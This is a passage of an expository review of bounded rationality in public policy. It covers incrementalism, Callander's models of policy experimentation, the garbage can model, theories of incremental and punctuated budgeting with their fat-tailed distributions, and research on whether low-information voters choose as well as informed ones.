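The argument for small steps held up even less well, and it was wrong in many realistic settings. In the training scheme, for example, suppose that the proposals change placements by one client instead of four, and that small changes are so easy to judge that the manager makes no mistakes. She gains one placement in half of all years, or 0.5 a year on average, which is less than the 0.8 she gained from big changes that she misjudged 30 percent of the time. Big changes produce larger average gains as long as she judges them correctly more than 62.5 percent of the time.

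Small steps make more sense when a scheme is already close to its best. If nine out of ten big proposals are harmful, a manager who judges correctly 70 percent of the time and keeps adopting what looks good will lose an average of 0.8 placements a year. Small steps also make sense when a mistake could not be reversed, because the average then does not show the outcome that matters most. Lindblom's advice therefore suits a well-run department better than a failing one, much as Dror had said.

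Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, calls Lindblom's 1959 article "a spent intellectual force", although Google Scholar listed 8,431 citations of it by March 2014. He thinks that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up well, because evidence on the limits of individual minds and the effects of conflicting preferences has grown stronger since 1959. The case for the branch method has had a more mixed history. Hardly anyone now discusses it as a complete strategy, but its parts, such as searching nearby, adapting step by step, and using many minds, are thriving, particularly in computer science and operations research. Bendor therefore corrects his 1995 remark that incrementalism had just faded away.

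A computer program for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, may start with any route, reverse a stretch of it, keep the change if the route is now shorter, and repeat this thousands of times. Bendor notes that such programs often also optimise at some stage, for example by choosing the best of all the nearby changes. The program can measure each route exactly and immediately, whereas an official who changes a training scheme may wait two years for results that a recession may have caused.

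### A fully rational search also stops early

*Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2011) models repeated elections in which policy makers can calculate perfectly but do not know which policy leads to which result. In each election, two candidates propose policies, the winner carries out theirs, and everyone sees what happens. Both candidates propose whatever suits the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of opinion, so the analysis only needs to follow her choices.

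In the model, policies and their outcomes each lie along a line, and the median voter's ideal outcome is zero. As policy moves along its line, the outcome tends to move in a known direction but also varies randomly, following a path called Brownian motion. The median voter knows the average slope and the amount of random variation, but not the path itself. If she has seen the result of one policy, she can predict the results of similar policies fairly well and those of distant policies badly, as Lindblom thought. She may also make the outcome worse by moving policy in the direction that seemed right.

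Her loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal, and an uncertain outcome adds its variance to the loss. Suppose that the present outcome is *o*, that each unit of policy change lowers it by 1 on average, and that each unit adds a variance of 4. If she moves policy by *d* units, her expected loss is

(*o* − *d*)² + 4*d*

This is smallest where *o* − *d* = 2, so she should aim for an expected outcome of 2, and keep the current policy if its outcome is already 2 or closer to zero. More generally, the cut-off is the variance per unit divided by twice the slope. She stops short of zero because each further unit of change adds the same risk, while the benefit shrinks as she gets closer to her ideal.

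If the present outcome is 10, she moves policy by 8 units, which cuts her expected loss from 100 to 2² + 4 × 8 = 36. If it is 3, she moves by only 1 unit, and her expected loss falls from 9 to 8. The best first step is large when the present outcome is bad, which is the opposite of what the branch method recommends. Callander's example of a bold experiment is the Federal Reserve's decision in October 1979 to target growth in the money supply. The Fed abandoned this policy after three years with mixed results, but the economist Benjamin Friedman thought the episode was very informative because it was so radical.

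The search can also go wrong. Suppose the voter who starts at 3 moves by 1 unit, hoping for 2, but the outcome is 3.5. To aim for 2 again she would have to move another 1.5 units, for an expected loss of 2² + 4 × 1.5 = 10. Her old policy gives a loss of only 9, so she goes back to it. Repeating it teaches her nothing new, so she makes the same choice at every later election. The chance that her first experiment ends this way is about 27 percent, even though she reasons perfectly and knows that an ideal policy exists.

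If an experiment overshoots the official's ideal outcome of zero, she searches between the two policies whose outcomes fall on either side of it. Her changes become smaller, and the longer this phase lasts, the closer an outcome must be to zero before she accepts it. Small steps therefore make sense late in the life of an issue.

An earlier draft, Callander (2008), also called *Searching for Good Policies*, reports 10,000 simulated histories for each of several starting points, using the slope and variance above. Policy got stuck at an outcome that was not good enough in 17 to 50 percent of them, depending on the starting point. On average, it changed between 1.5 and 4.1 times before settling. A worse starting point often led to a better final result, because voters in a mildly bad situation experiment timidly and give up easily.

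These voters care only about the coming period, so they ignore what an experiment could help them learn for later, which makes experimenting less attractive. Callander notes that more patient voters can also get stuck if they discount the future at all.

Seeing a government stop searching and settle for a mediocre policy does not distinguish Simon's theory of satisficing from Callander's model. The voter who rejects an outcome of 3, tries something else, fails, and then accepts 3 behaves just like someone whose aspiration level has fallen after a disappointment. But Callander's voters become stricter after an experiment overshoots, whereas nothing in Simon's account would make aspirations rise after a bad result. Evidence on how standards change after different kinds of failure could therefore help to distinguish the two theories.

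### Who experiments, and for whom

Later models include more than one decision maker. In *Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (Callander and Hummel, 2014), an office holder who would otherwise leave policy unchanged tries something new because he expects to lose power. His successor will learn from the result, so a well-chosen experiment can lead her to choose policies he prefers, even though no law binds her to do so.

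Governments can also learn from one another's experiments, which fits Lindblom's hope that many decision makers will do better than one, but each government is tempted to wait and let others take the risks. Callander and Harstad (2012) find that differences in policy preferences reduce this temptation. California experiments with environmental standards because no other state will do it the way California wants, and Alabama does the same with school vouchers. These differences also make each state's experiments less useful to the others, though. Here too, the value of having several decision makers depends on how much they disagree.

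Officials can also disagree about facts. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* models a superior and a subordinate who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. The superior sometimes lets the subordinate carry out a policy that she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will change his mind. An outsider would think she had judged the policy badly, but her aim is to gain his cooperation later.

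### When problems, solutions and people meet by chance

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) drops the earlier assumptions that policy makers know roughly what they want and keep working on one problem. The model builds on the tradition of *Organizations*, the 1958 book James March wrote with Simon. Cohen, March and Olsen based it largely on studies of universities, and it applies to what they call organised anarchies, where people have inconsistent goals, do not understand how their organisation gets its results, and join or leave decisions as their time allows.

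Four streams run through such an organisation: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when it has to decide something. A solution can come before a problem, as when someone who sells or likes computers looks for a problem that computers could solve. Each occasion for choice is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

A university committee might struggle to appoint a dean because staff use its meetings to complain about parking, teaching loads and the library, and no candidate can satisfy them all. If staff then take their complaints to the annual budget discussion, the committee can appoint a dean within a week, but the problems remain unsolved. Cohen and colleagues call this decision by flight. If the committee had appointed the dean before anyone brought up parking, it would have been a decision by oversight. In a decision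 by resolution, people work on the problems until they solve them.

The computer model has ten choices, twenty problems and ten participants, and runs for twenty periods. A choice can be made only when it has enough "energy" to deal with all the problems attached to it. In each period, every participant works on the choice closest to completion among those open to them, and every problem attaches itself to a choice by the same rule. Cohen and colleagues ran 324 combinations, varying the total workload, who could take part in which choice, which problems could be raised where, and how energy varied with a participant's importance.

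The participants always had enough energy in total to solve every problem. Yet on average 12.3 of the 20 problems were still unsolved at the end, although the participants had made nine of the ten choices. The share of choices that solved any problem depended heavily on the workload and on the rules about where people could raise a problem:

| Workload | Any problem may go to any choice | Important problems may go to more choices | Each problem may go to only one choice |
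|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Restricting where people can raise problems produces more real solutions, but problems wait longer for a suitable occasion, and decisions mostly take longer. In the hierarchical versions of the model, important choices solved fewer problems than unimportant ones. Among the choices that came up early, participants made 86 percent of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54 percent of the unimportant ones.

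These figures depend on the program's rules. Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran the program in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) and found that its participants move together from choice to choice. If all ten people may take part in every choice, and each goes to the one closest to completion, they all go to the same one. Cohen and colleagues had reported that decision makers and problems tend to follow each other between choices, and had suggested that this is why people in universities feel they are always discussing the same things. That pattern may be mostly a product of the rule. The program also has no separate solutions, only a number that sets how much of the participants' energy is effective, so it cannot represent people with a ready solution looking for a problem to apply it to. Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the verbal theory are incompatible, and that the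 verbal theory was too vague to build on.

In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2001) replied that his critics' plan to rescue parts of the garbage can theory was alien to its spirit, and accused them of "unproductive tribal warfare". Some sociologists saw the dispute as a clash of temperaments. A passage quoted in Kieran Healy's *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review* (2010) contrasts "realists", who assume that someone must be cheating or asleep when organisations adopt rules they do not follow, with scholars who find this normal. That difference may explain the tone of the exchange, but it does not fix the faults in the program.

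The verbal idea has found better support in fieldwork. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s, reported that supporters of urban mass transit had presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and later for the energy shortage. Mass transit was thus a solution in search of a problem, but its supporters knew exactly what they wanted and changed their argument to suit whatever problem the government was attending to. Limited attention in Washington and purposeful lobbying are enough to explain the case, without supposing that anyone's goals were unclear.

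## Why do government budgets change little in most years and then jump?

Budgets are useful for testing ideas about limited attention because governments record them every year, in the same unit, for every subject they deal with. Most American federal programmes get roughly what they got the year before, but a few get sudden large increases. Adjusted for inflation, funding for housing assistance rose from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014.

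### Last year's sum as the starting point

Aaron Wildavsky explained why budgets change little in most years in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Nobody reviews a whole budget from zero. Officials share an expectation, which he called the base, that a programme will continue at about its present level, and they expect it to get its "fair share" of any general increase or cut. Congress then argues over the small part that is new, much as Lindblom's officials consider only policies close to the present one.

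With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, Wildavsky turned this account into two equations in 1966:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *b* × *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *a* × *x*<sub>t</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>

An agency's request this year (*x*<sub>t</sub>) is a fixed multiple *b* of what Congress granted last year (*y*<sub>t−1</sub>), plus a random shock *u*. Congress grants a fixed share *a* of the request, plus a shock *v* of its own. Suppose an agency received $100 million last year, always asks for 10 percent more, and usually gets 95 percent of its request. With some invented shocks, three years might look like this, in millions of dollars:

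| Year | 110% of last grant | Agency's shock | Request | 95% of request | Congress's shock | Grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | +2.0 | 112.0 | 106.4 | −1.4 | 105.0 | +5.0% |
| 2 | 115.5 | −0.5 | 115.0 | 109.25 | +0.75 | 110.0 | +4.8% |
| 3 | 121.0 | 0 | 121.0 | 114.95 | −2.95 | 112.0 | +1.8% |

Without shocks, the grant would grow by 4.5 percent a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). The effect of each shock lasts because it becomes part of the next year's base. After its bad third year, the agency starts the next year from $112 million, and nobody compensates it for the loss.

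Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky fitted several versions of these equations to 56 non-defence agencies for the years 1947 to 1963, and found that they summarised the requests and grants accurately. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because almost any rule fits a series that keeps growing. If a budget rises from $100 million to $200 million over twenty years, by an average of $5 million a year, a rule that typically misses by $5 million still accounts for about 97 percent of the variation in the budget's size, even though its error is as large as the average yearly change. Such a rule is almost no help in predicting which years will bring more money.

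The equations for many agencies also needed new values of *a* and *b* partway through, and these breaks clustered in the first budgets of the Eisenhower administration. The equations can describe such a break only after it happens. In 1973 Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp argued, using the example of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a steady total for an agency can hide rises and falls in its programmes' funding. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) list many more objections to the model's concepts, measures and statistics. They conclude that the model did not survive these objections, but that nobody had offered a viable alternative.

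The equations fit long periods better than this suggests. Growth by a fixed percentage is exponential, and *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) found three periods of pure exponential growth in American federal spending between 1791 and 2010, separated by wars or economic collapse. Wildavsky's account therefore fits total spending between upheavals but does not explain the upheavals themselves.

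### Trying one option after another

In 1980, the political scientist John Padgett proposed a single decision procedure to explain both the quiet years and the jumps. *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research* argued that the high correlations had misled researchers, since quite different ways of deciding can produce them. Padgett suggested looking at the whole distribution of changes, including how many programmes change by 2 percent, how many by 10 percent and how many by 50 percent.

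In his serial judgment model, a budget officer first learns whether a programme's budget should go up or down, which depends on the political and fiscal climate. She then considers a limited number of distinct options in order, starting with those nearest the base. She judges each one informally and stops at the first she finds acceptable. This is Simon's satisficing, except that Simon did not specify the order of the options.

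Suppose a budget officer considers changes of 2 percent, 4 percent, 6 percent and so on, in that order, and takes the first acceptable one. If each has a 40 percent chance of being acceptable, 40 percent of programmes change by 2 percent, and 78 percent change by no more than 6 percent. A change above 30 percent requires the officer to reject fifteen options in a row, which has a probability of 0.6<sup>15</sup>, or about 1 in 2,100. If changes followed a bell curve with the same spread, the chance would be about 1 in 475,000.

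Large changes become much more common if programmes differ. Suppose one programme in ten is in trouble, and each option for it has only a 10 percent chance of being acceptable. About 21 percent of the troubled programmes will then change by more than 30 percent, as will about 1 in 48 of all programmes. The officer uses the same routine for a programme whose budget barely changes and for one whose budget doubles. Padgett therefore described radical and even "catastrophic" changes as a normal result of budgeting.

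### Too many problems and too little attention

In Padgett's model, the officer looks at every programme, but Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the fact that governments cannot do this. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the biologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had used it for species that stay much the same for a long time and then change quickly.

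One of their cases was nuclear power. In the 1950s a small circle of officials, legislators and companies ran American nuclear policy, and most people associated nuclear power with progress. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and challenged it in courts, in licensing hearings and before state regulators. Support for the industry then collapsed, and utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978.

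Jones and Baumgartner later gave this pattern a psychological basis, which they called disproportionate information processing:

1. Signals about many problems reach a government at once. Committees and agencies can handle routine matters side by side, but a cabinet or a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time.
2. Subjects without attention stay roughly as they are, even if the signals about them get worse. The gap between policy and need grows.
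3. A disaster, a scandal or a striking new figure eventually brings one of these subjects to the top. Politicians see it in a new light, and each one's interest makes it more urgent for the others.
4. They respond to the whole backlog at once, and often to more than the backlog. Then attention moves on.

Suppose the need for flood defences grows by 3 points a year. A government that responded proportionately would add 3 points of spending every year. A government that overlooks the subject adds nothing for four years. If a flood in the fifth year makes it respond to the whole backlog, it adds 15 points at once to make up for the years it neglected. In a panic, it may add 20 and cut some of that later.

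### From bell curves to fat tails

To test this theory, researchers need to know what budgets would look like if governments responded in proportion to events. Jones and Baumgartner base their answer on the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent influences, none of them dominant, roughly follows a bell curve. If 100 independent signals about a programme each move its budget up or down by half a percent, most of them cancel out. The typical change is about 5 percent, and a change of more than 20 percent should occur about once in 16,000 cases.

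Under Wildavsky's equations, annual budget changes follow a bell curve if the shocks do. Changes above 20 percent would then be almost absent from the standard American data set, which contains 3,699 annual changes across 60 spending categories from 1947 to 2014. Instead, the distribution has a very tall centre, few moderate changes, and "fat tails", meaning that extreme changes are much more common than in a bell curve.

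The usual measure of this shape is L-kurtosis. Its numerator is the gap between the largest and smallest of four randomly drawn changes, minus three times the gap between the middle two, averaged over all possible draws. Its denominator is twice the average gap between two randomly drawn changes. L-kurtosis is 0 for evenly spread data and 0.123 for a bell curve, and it approaches 1 when nearly all changes are tiny and a few are enormous. It is about 0.58 for the American data.

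In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues looked for this pattern in several Western democracies, including Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and in some local governments. They pooled the annual percentage changes in all spending categories and plotted how often changes of each size occur, using logarithmic scales on both axes. On this plot, a straight line suggests a power law, in which the frequency of a change of size *s* is proportional to *s*<sup>−*α*</sup>. A smaller *α* means a fatter tail.

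Jones and colleagues found fat tails in all the budgets they studied, under both presidents and prime ministers. In most countries, increases were more prone to extremes than cuts, and national budgets were more prone to them than local ones. The exponents also varied between countries in line with their formal institutions. They concluded that the way people and organisations process information probably determines the general shape of the distribution, while institutions determine how pronounced it is. The comparison across institutions rests on only a handful of countries, which also differ in many other ways.

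The claim that budget changes follow a power law has also weakened. A nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot does not prove a power law, because other fat-tailed curves look almost straight too. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, reanalysed 204 annual changes in American federal outlays that Christian Breunig and Jones had published in 2011. He generated thousands of artificial data sets from a power law and counted how many fitted it worse than the real data did. A share of 10 percent or less would have ruled out a power law. The shares were 25 percent for total outlays, 62 percent for domestic spending and 42 percent for defence, so a power law is possible.

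Three other curves, the exponential, the log-normal and the Weibull, fitted about as well as the power law, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each tail had only 48 to 69 observations. The exponential is the smooth version of the shape predicted by Padgett's simplest model, in which a budget officer works through a list. These figures therefore cannot show whether extreme changes are as common as a power law implies or only as common as Padgett's model predicts.

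Researchers also disagree about how to measure this pattern. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022) prefer the measure that economists use for income inequality, because it shows directly how concentrated change is. For the flood defences, the Gini coefficient is 0 if the government adds 3 points every year and 0.8 if it adds all 15 in the fifth. Workman and Thomas (2024) also discuss how best to measure the tails. A better measure describes the distribution of budget changes more accurately but does not identify its cause.

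### Other routes to the same shape

The case for disproportionate attention assumes that a government responding proportionately would produce budget changes that follow a bell curve. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (Desmarais 2019) shows that this requires the signals to be equally variable at all times. Suppose a government responds exactly in proportion to its signals, and the changes within each year follow a bell curve. The typical change is 3 percent in nine years out of ten and 15 percent in the tenth. When all the years are pooled, more than 3 percent of changes exceed 15 percent, nearly five times as many as under a single bell curve with the same overall spread. The paper also finds that the variability of answers to a major opinion survey question shifts over time, so the assumption of constant variability is doubtful for at least one plausible signal.

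The events governments respond to can also have fat tails. Most years bring no war or pandemic, so a government that spends in proportion to the danger will usually change its budget little, but in a few years it will change it enormously.

Pooling different kinds of spending, like pooling different years, can produce fat tails that no single category has. This would happen if, for example, pensions always changed by about 2 percent and disaster relief by about 40. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010), in *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, found that Danish and American budget changes look much alike when pooled, despite large differences between spending categories.

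Bookkeeping can also create jumps. The American data record budget authority, which is the money Congress allows agencies to commit. A rent contract lasting decades therefore counts in full in the year it starts. This explains a good part of the jump in housing assistance, which coincided with a new programme of long-term rent subsidies. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium*, dropped suspect series and found that the overall distribution changed little. The fat tails do not come from looking at single years either. Almost 65 percent of the annual changes in the American data belong to runs of four years or more in one direction, and their L-kurtosis is 0.584, compared with 0.574 for the rest.

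The rival that is hardest to exclude is institutional friction, the cost of getting a change through committees, coalition partners and courts. Friction can produce jumps even if everyone pays full attention. Return to the flood defences, and suppose that a gap of *g* points between need and policy does damage of *g*² a year, and that negotiating any change costs 500 in the same units. Closing the gap every year costs 500 a year. Closing it every fifth year costs (0 + 9 + 36 + 81 + 144 + 500) ÷ 5 = 154 a year, which is less than any other interval would cost. A fully rational government would therefore choose 0, 0, 0, 0, 15, the same series as the government that forgot about floods. (Other parts of political science also have to deal with rival models that fit the same data.)

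In a 2006 draft of their comparative study, *Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?*, Jones, Baumgartner and their co-authors judged that friction alone was unlikely to explain the fat tails, and gave a role to urgency that spreads from one politician to the next. Friction may still be part of the answer. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) tried to separate it from the limits of attention by splitting both into more specific causes.

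### Telling the causes apart

The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series* that many mechanisms produce the same distribution, so a researcher should look for other consequences of the favoured mechanism that its rivals do not share.

If attention is scarce, a financial crash should leave less of it for unrelated subjects such as abortion law or air quality. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues, 2019) examined social, environmental and morality policy in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013. During economic crises, policy areas remote from the economy changed in smaller steps and jumped less often, but their jumps were particularly extreme. Explanations based on unusual events or on pooling do not predict this. Friction could account for it only if crises made unrelated laws harder to pass. The study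 measured policies, not spending, so a shortage of money is a less likely explanation than it would be for budgets.

Over-correction is another clue, because a government that finds budget changes hard to negotiate has no reason to raise a budget sharply and reverse the increase at once. Carla Flink and Scott Robinson (2020) studied more than 1,000 Texas school districts over nearly twenty years and found that opposite changes immediately offset a significant number of jumps. Some of these reversals may be over-reactions, but a district that builds a school will also spend heavily for a year or two and then stop. Xiao, Wang and Liu (2020) found in *Budgetary punctuations* that capital projects, entitlement spending and other fiscal practices influence the pattern of budget changes in Hong Kong.

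Evidence on friction is mixed. Xiao and colleagues also studied filibusters against capital projects in Hong Kong's legislature, and associated democratisation with more friction and larger jumps. But in Brazil, Malta, Russia and Turkey, budget changes had fatter tails in the less free periods, even though authoritarian rulers faced fewer vetoes than democratic ones. A plausible reason is that rulers who suppress criticism learn of problems late, so the explanation again rests on information.

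Epp and Baumgartner (2017), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations*, studied not only friction but also the tasks and the agencies that handle them. They found that a budget's stability depends on institutional capacity, outside crises, and whether slow demographic trends drive the spending. A pension office can forecast the number of pensioners years ahead, so it needs little attention from ministers to keep up. This fits Simon's view that both the task and the mind matter, but it also allows for steady budgets where events are steady.

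Friction and attention may also vary over time within a country. Brock and Mallinson (2024), in *Measuring the stasis*, found that American budget changes became more fat-tailed between 1948 and 2020, while the passage of laws became less so. They attribute this to partisan polarisation, which has led Congress to pass fewer laws with more at stake in each. The timing fits, but one country's history is not enough to rule out other causes that grew over the same decades.

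Research published in 2025 examines other regions and shocks from abroad. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Latin American Budgets* (Cordara 2025) tests central government spending in 14 countries over more than two decades for normality. Such tests can reject a normal distribution, but they cannot identify why the data depart from it. Cavalieri (2025) argues that studies of budgets have mostly focused on domestic conditions and neglected influences from abroad.

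The COVID-19 pandemic is an extreme example of an outside influence. In *The other side of chaos*, Workman and Thomas (2025) studied how the pandemic and the federal response affected the budgets of American local governments, and pointed out that large increases, like deep cuts, can be difficult to manage. A town that received a sudden federal grant in 2021 had a jump in its budget even if its council had overlooked nothing. To count that jump as evidence of limited attention, a researcher would have to know what the town needed beforehand and what its council did with the warnings it had.

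## Can voters with little information choose as well as informed ones?

Voters have no staff to sort the news for them, as governments do, and since one vote almost never decides an election, they have little reason to spend much of their spare time on it. Surveys regularly find that most citizens know few political facts. How much this matters depends on whether they would vote differently if they knew more. If a couple of easily found clues lead a voter to the candidate she would have picked after a month of study, she can skip the study and still vote the same way.

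### Cheap clues

Samuel Popkin, a political scientist who had advised presidential candidates, made the best-known optimistic case in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). In his account, people learn a good deal about politics without trying. They learn about inflation from shopping and about interest rates from having a mortgage. They infer the rest, for example by judging from a governor's manner whether he ran his state well and would make a good president. Popkin called this low-information rationality.

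While campaigning against Ronald Reagan for the 1976 Republican nomination, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale in Texas without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably hold this against him, because familiarity with a group's culture is an "obvious and easy test" of whether a politician can relate to its problems. The political scientist Larry Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, accepted that the test is easy but asked whether it is reliable. Neither he nor Popkin knew whether Ford cared less about Mexican Americans than Reagan did. Finding out whether a clue works requires comparing voters who rely on it with voters who have the facts.

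*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) compares the choices of voters with little information and informed voters on five California ballot measures from November 1988, which concerned car insurance and the lawyers who sue over accidents. The proposals were complicated and did not divide the two big parties, so party labels were little help. The insurance industry's campaign cost about $60 million, the most in the state's history according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*, and some of the money went to groups that looked like consumer organisations.

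Arthur Lupia questioned 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked them four questions about which measures would introduce no-fault insurance (each driver's own insurer pays, whoever caused the accident), give good drivers a discount, limit lawyers' fees, or stop insurers from discriminating between neighbourhoods. He also checked which voters knew the insurance industry's position on each measure.

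The table compares other groups of voters with those who did well on the four questions and also knew the industry's position. The last three columns show the difference in the yes vote between each group and these voters, in percentage points. The list of sponsors is from the Los Angeles Times' *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, and the statewide results are from the same paper's *STATE ELECTION RETURNS*.

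| Measure | Sponsor | Statewide yes vote | Uninformed, knew industry's position | Informed, did not know it | Uninformed, did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 41.0% | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | An insurer and a legislator | 13.3% | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader, consumer advocate | 51.1% | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 25.3% | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
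| 106 | Insurance industry | 46.7% | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Uninformed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like the benchmark group, while those who did not know it differed by up to 49 points. Knowing who wanted a measure was even more useful than knowing what was in it, since informed voters who did not know the industry's position also differed widely from the benchmark group. This is probably because a driver who wants lower premiums, and assumes that insurers want higher ones, can find out what insurers favour and vote the other way.

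Lupia's scoring made the result look stronger than it was. A respondent earned points for measures she correctly left unticked, even if she had skipped the question, so someone ticking boxes at random had a 48 percent chance of counting as informed. Adding a point for each correct tick and subtracting one for each wrong tick widens the gaps between informed voters and uninformed voters with the cue to between 3 and 8 points. Uninformed voters without the cue are still 11 to 36 points away from informed voters, so the pattern holds in a weaker form.

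Voters also did not receive the cue at random. Those who knew the industry's position may have followed the campaign more closely or disliked insurers more, and either difference would help to explain why they voted alike. The comparison also relies on the assumption that informed voters vote for what they want. Researchers who tested this assumption on a later California measure, Proposition 7, found that knowing the facts about the measure did not help voters to vote in line with their preferences.

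### When to believe a cue

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when someone else's advice can replace knowledge. According to Newswise (1998), they argued that a voter can choose reasonably without full information if she has "the ability to predict the consequences of actions". Advice improves her predictions only if the adviser knows something she doesn't and has a reason to be truthful. The adviser may share her interests. If not, the reason has to come from outside their relationship, such as a penalty for lying, a good chance that someone will check the claim, or an effort or expense that only a person who cares about the outcome would take on.

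Suppose voters think a measure is as likely as not to lower taxi fares, and then a taxi firm tells them it will. The firm tells the truth if it shares their interest in low fares and lies if it doesn't. Voters who think it 80 percent likely that the firm shares their interest should now be 80 percent confident that fares will fall. Voters who think it 50 percent likely learn nothing from the claim.

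A penalty for lying can make a firm's claim believable whatever the firm wants. If the firm would gain $200,000 from a successful lie and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, any fine above $800,000 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain (0.25 × $800,000 = $200,000). Voters who know this can believe the firm even if they dislike it.

However, voters act on their opinion of the adviser, which may be wrong. An insurer posing as a consumer group can persuade people while misinforming them. Lupia and McCubbins therefore separated the conditions under which advice persuades from those under which it enlightens. In their laboratory experiments, participants guessed the results of hidden coin tosses with advice from another participant, who in some rounds profited from their mistakes. Guessers tended to follow the advice when they shared interests with the adviser or the adviser faced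 a penalty for lying, and to ignore it otherwise.

The Californian insurers were useful to voters, even though many voters saw them as opponents, because the industry could not easily disguise that it had sponsored two of the measures and spent heavily against Nader's. Its advice alone would not have been a reliable guide, since an opponent who knows that people do the reverse of what she advises can reverse her advice. This helps explain the industry's use of front groups, which hid its involvement, the fact that helped uninformed voters most.

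### Simulating an informed electorate

In most elections, voters cannot choose well just by knowing one lobby's position. *Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996) estimated how a lack of information affected voting in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. It used national surveys in which interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent seemed. Bartels estimated how the vote depended on characteristics such as age, income, race, religion and union membership, allowing the effect of each to vary with how well informed people were. He then calculated how the same people would have voted if all of them had been at the top of the information scale.

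For example, suppose 70 percent of the best-informed union members vote Democratic, but only 55 percent of the least informed do. The simulation raises a badly informed union member's chance of voting Democratic from 55 to 70 percent. If 45 percent of badly informed business owners and 30 percent of well-informed ones vote Democratic, the simulation lowers a badly informed owner's chance from 45 to 30 percent. If the two badly informed groups are equally large, the changes cancel out and the Democrats get half their combined vote with or without the simulated change, even though each person's chance of voting Democratic changes by 15 points.

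Bartels tested two popular defences of uninformed voters, that cues let them vote as if they were informed and that individual mistakes cancel out in a large electorate, and found that neither held up. The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Most of these errors cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have done with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. A 5-point gain in vote share changes the margin between two candidates by 10 points, and the margin was smaller than that in four of the six elections studied.

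The estimate assumes that an informed nurse and an uninformed nurse of the same age, income and religion differ only in what they know. They may also differ in conviction, because people who follow politics often do so out of strong views they already hold, and teaching the uninformed nurse the facts would not give her those views. Parties would also campaign differently if every voter were fully informed, so the simulation cannot show who would have won. The simulation is better evidence that cues do not make informed and uninformed people vote alike than of how the uninformed should have voted.

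### Campaigns on a computer screen

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk tried to observe voters' reasoning directly. Earlier experimenters had often let participants explore a fixed grid of facts about candidates at leisure. Real campaigns are messier, so Lau and Redlawsk made the information move. A participant first answers questions about her own politics. Headings, such as a candidate's name with "abortion" or "endorsed by", then scroll down a computer screen, with only a few visible at once. She can click on one to read more, but the others keep moving while she reads, so she misses some. Facts that are easy to find in real campaigns appear more often, and a political advertisement occasionally takes over the screen. After a primary and a general election, she votes. The computer records everything she opens, in order.

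In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (2012) use two related measures of whether a voter chose well. In the first, participants read full information about the candidates after the election, without time pressure, and say whether they would still vote the same way. About 70 percent stood by their vote in the early experiments. In the second, the researchers compute the correct vote from the voter's stated preferences and the candidates' positions.

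Researchers can also apply a version of the second measure to national surveys, where they cannot rerun the campaign. It combines factors such as a respondent's party loyalty, her agreement with the candidates on issues and her view of the president's performance. By this standard, about 75 percent of voters voted correctly in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. A later update, quoted in National Review, found that a little over three-quarters did so across nine elections and called this a "very clear and emphatic" answer to doubts about ordinary citizens.

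Tossing a coin between two candidates would produce a correct vote half the time, so Lau and Redlawsk's figure of 75 percent is halfway between guessing and perfection. Bartels described his own result in almost the same way, placing actual votes about halfway between coin flips and fully informed votes. The two findings are much closer numerically than their reputation for contradicting each other suggests.

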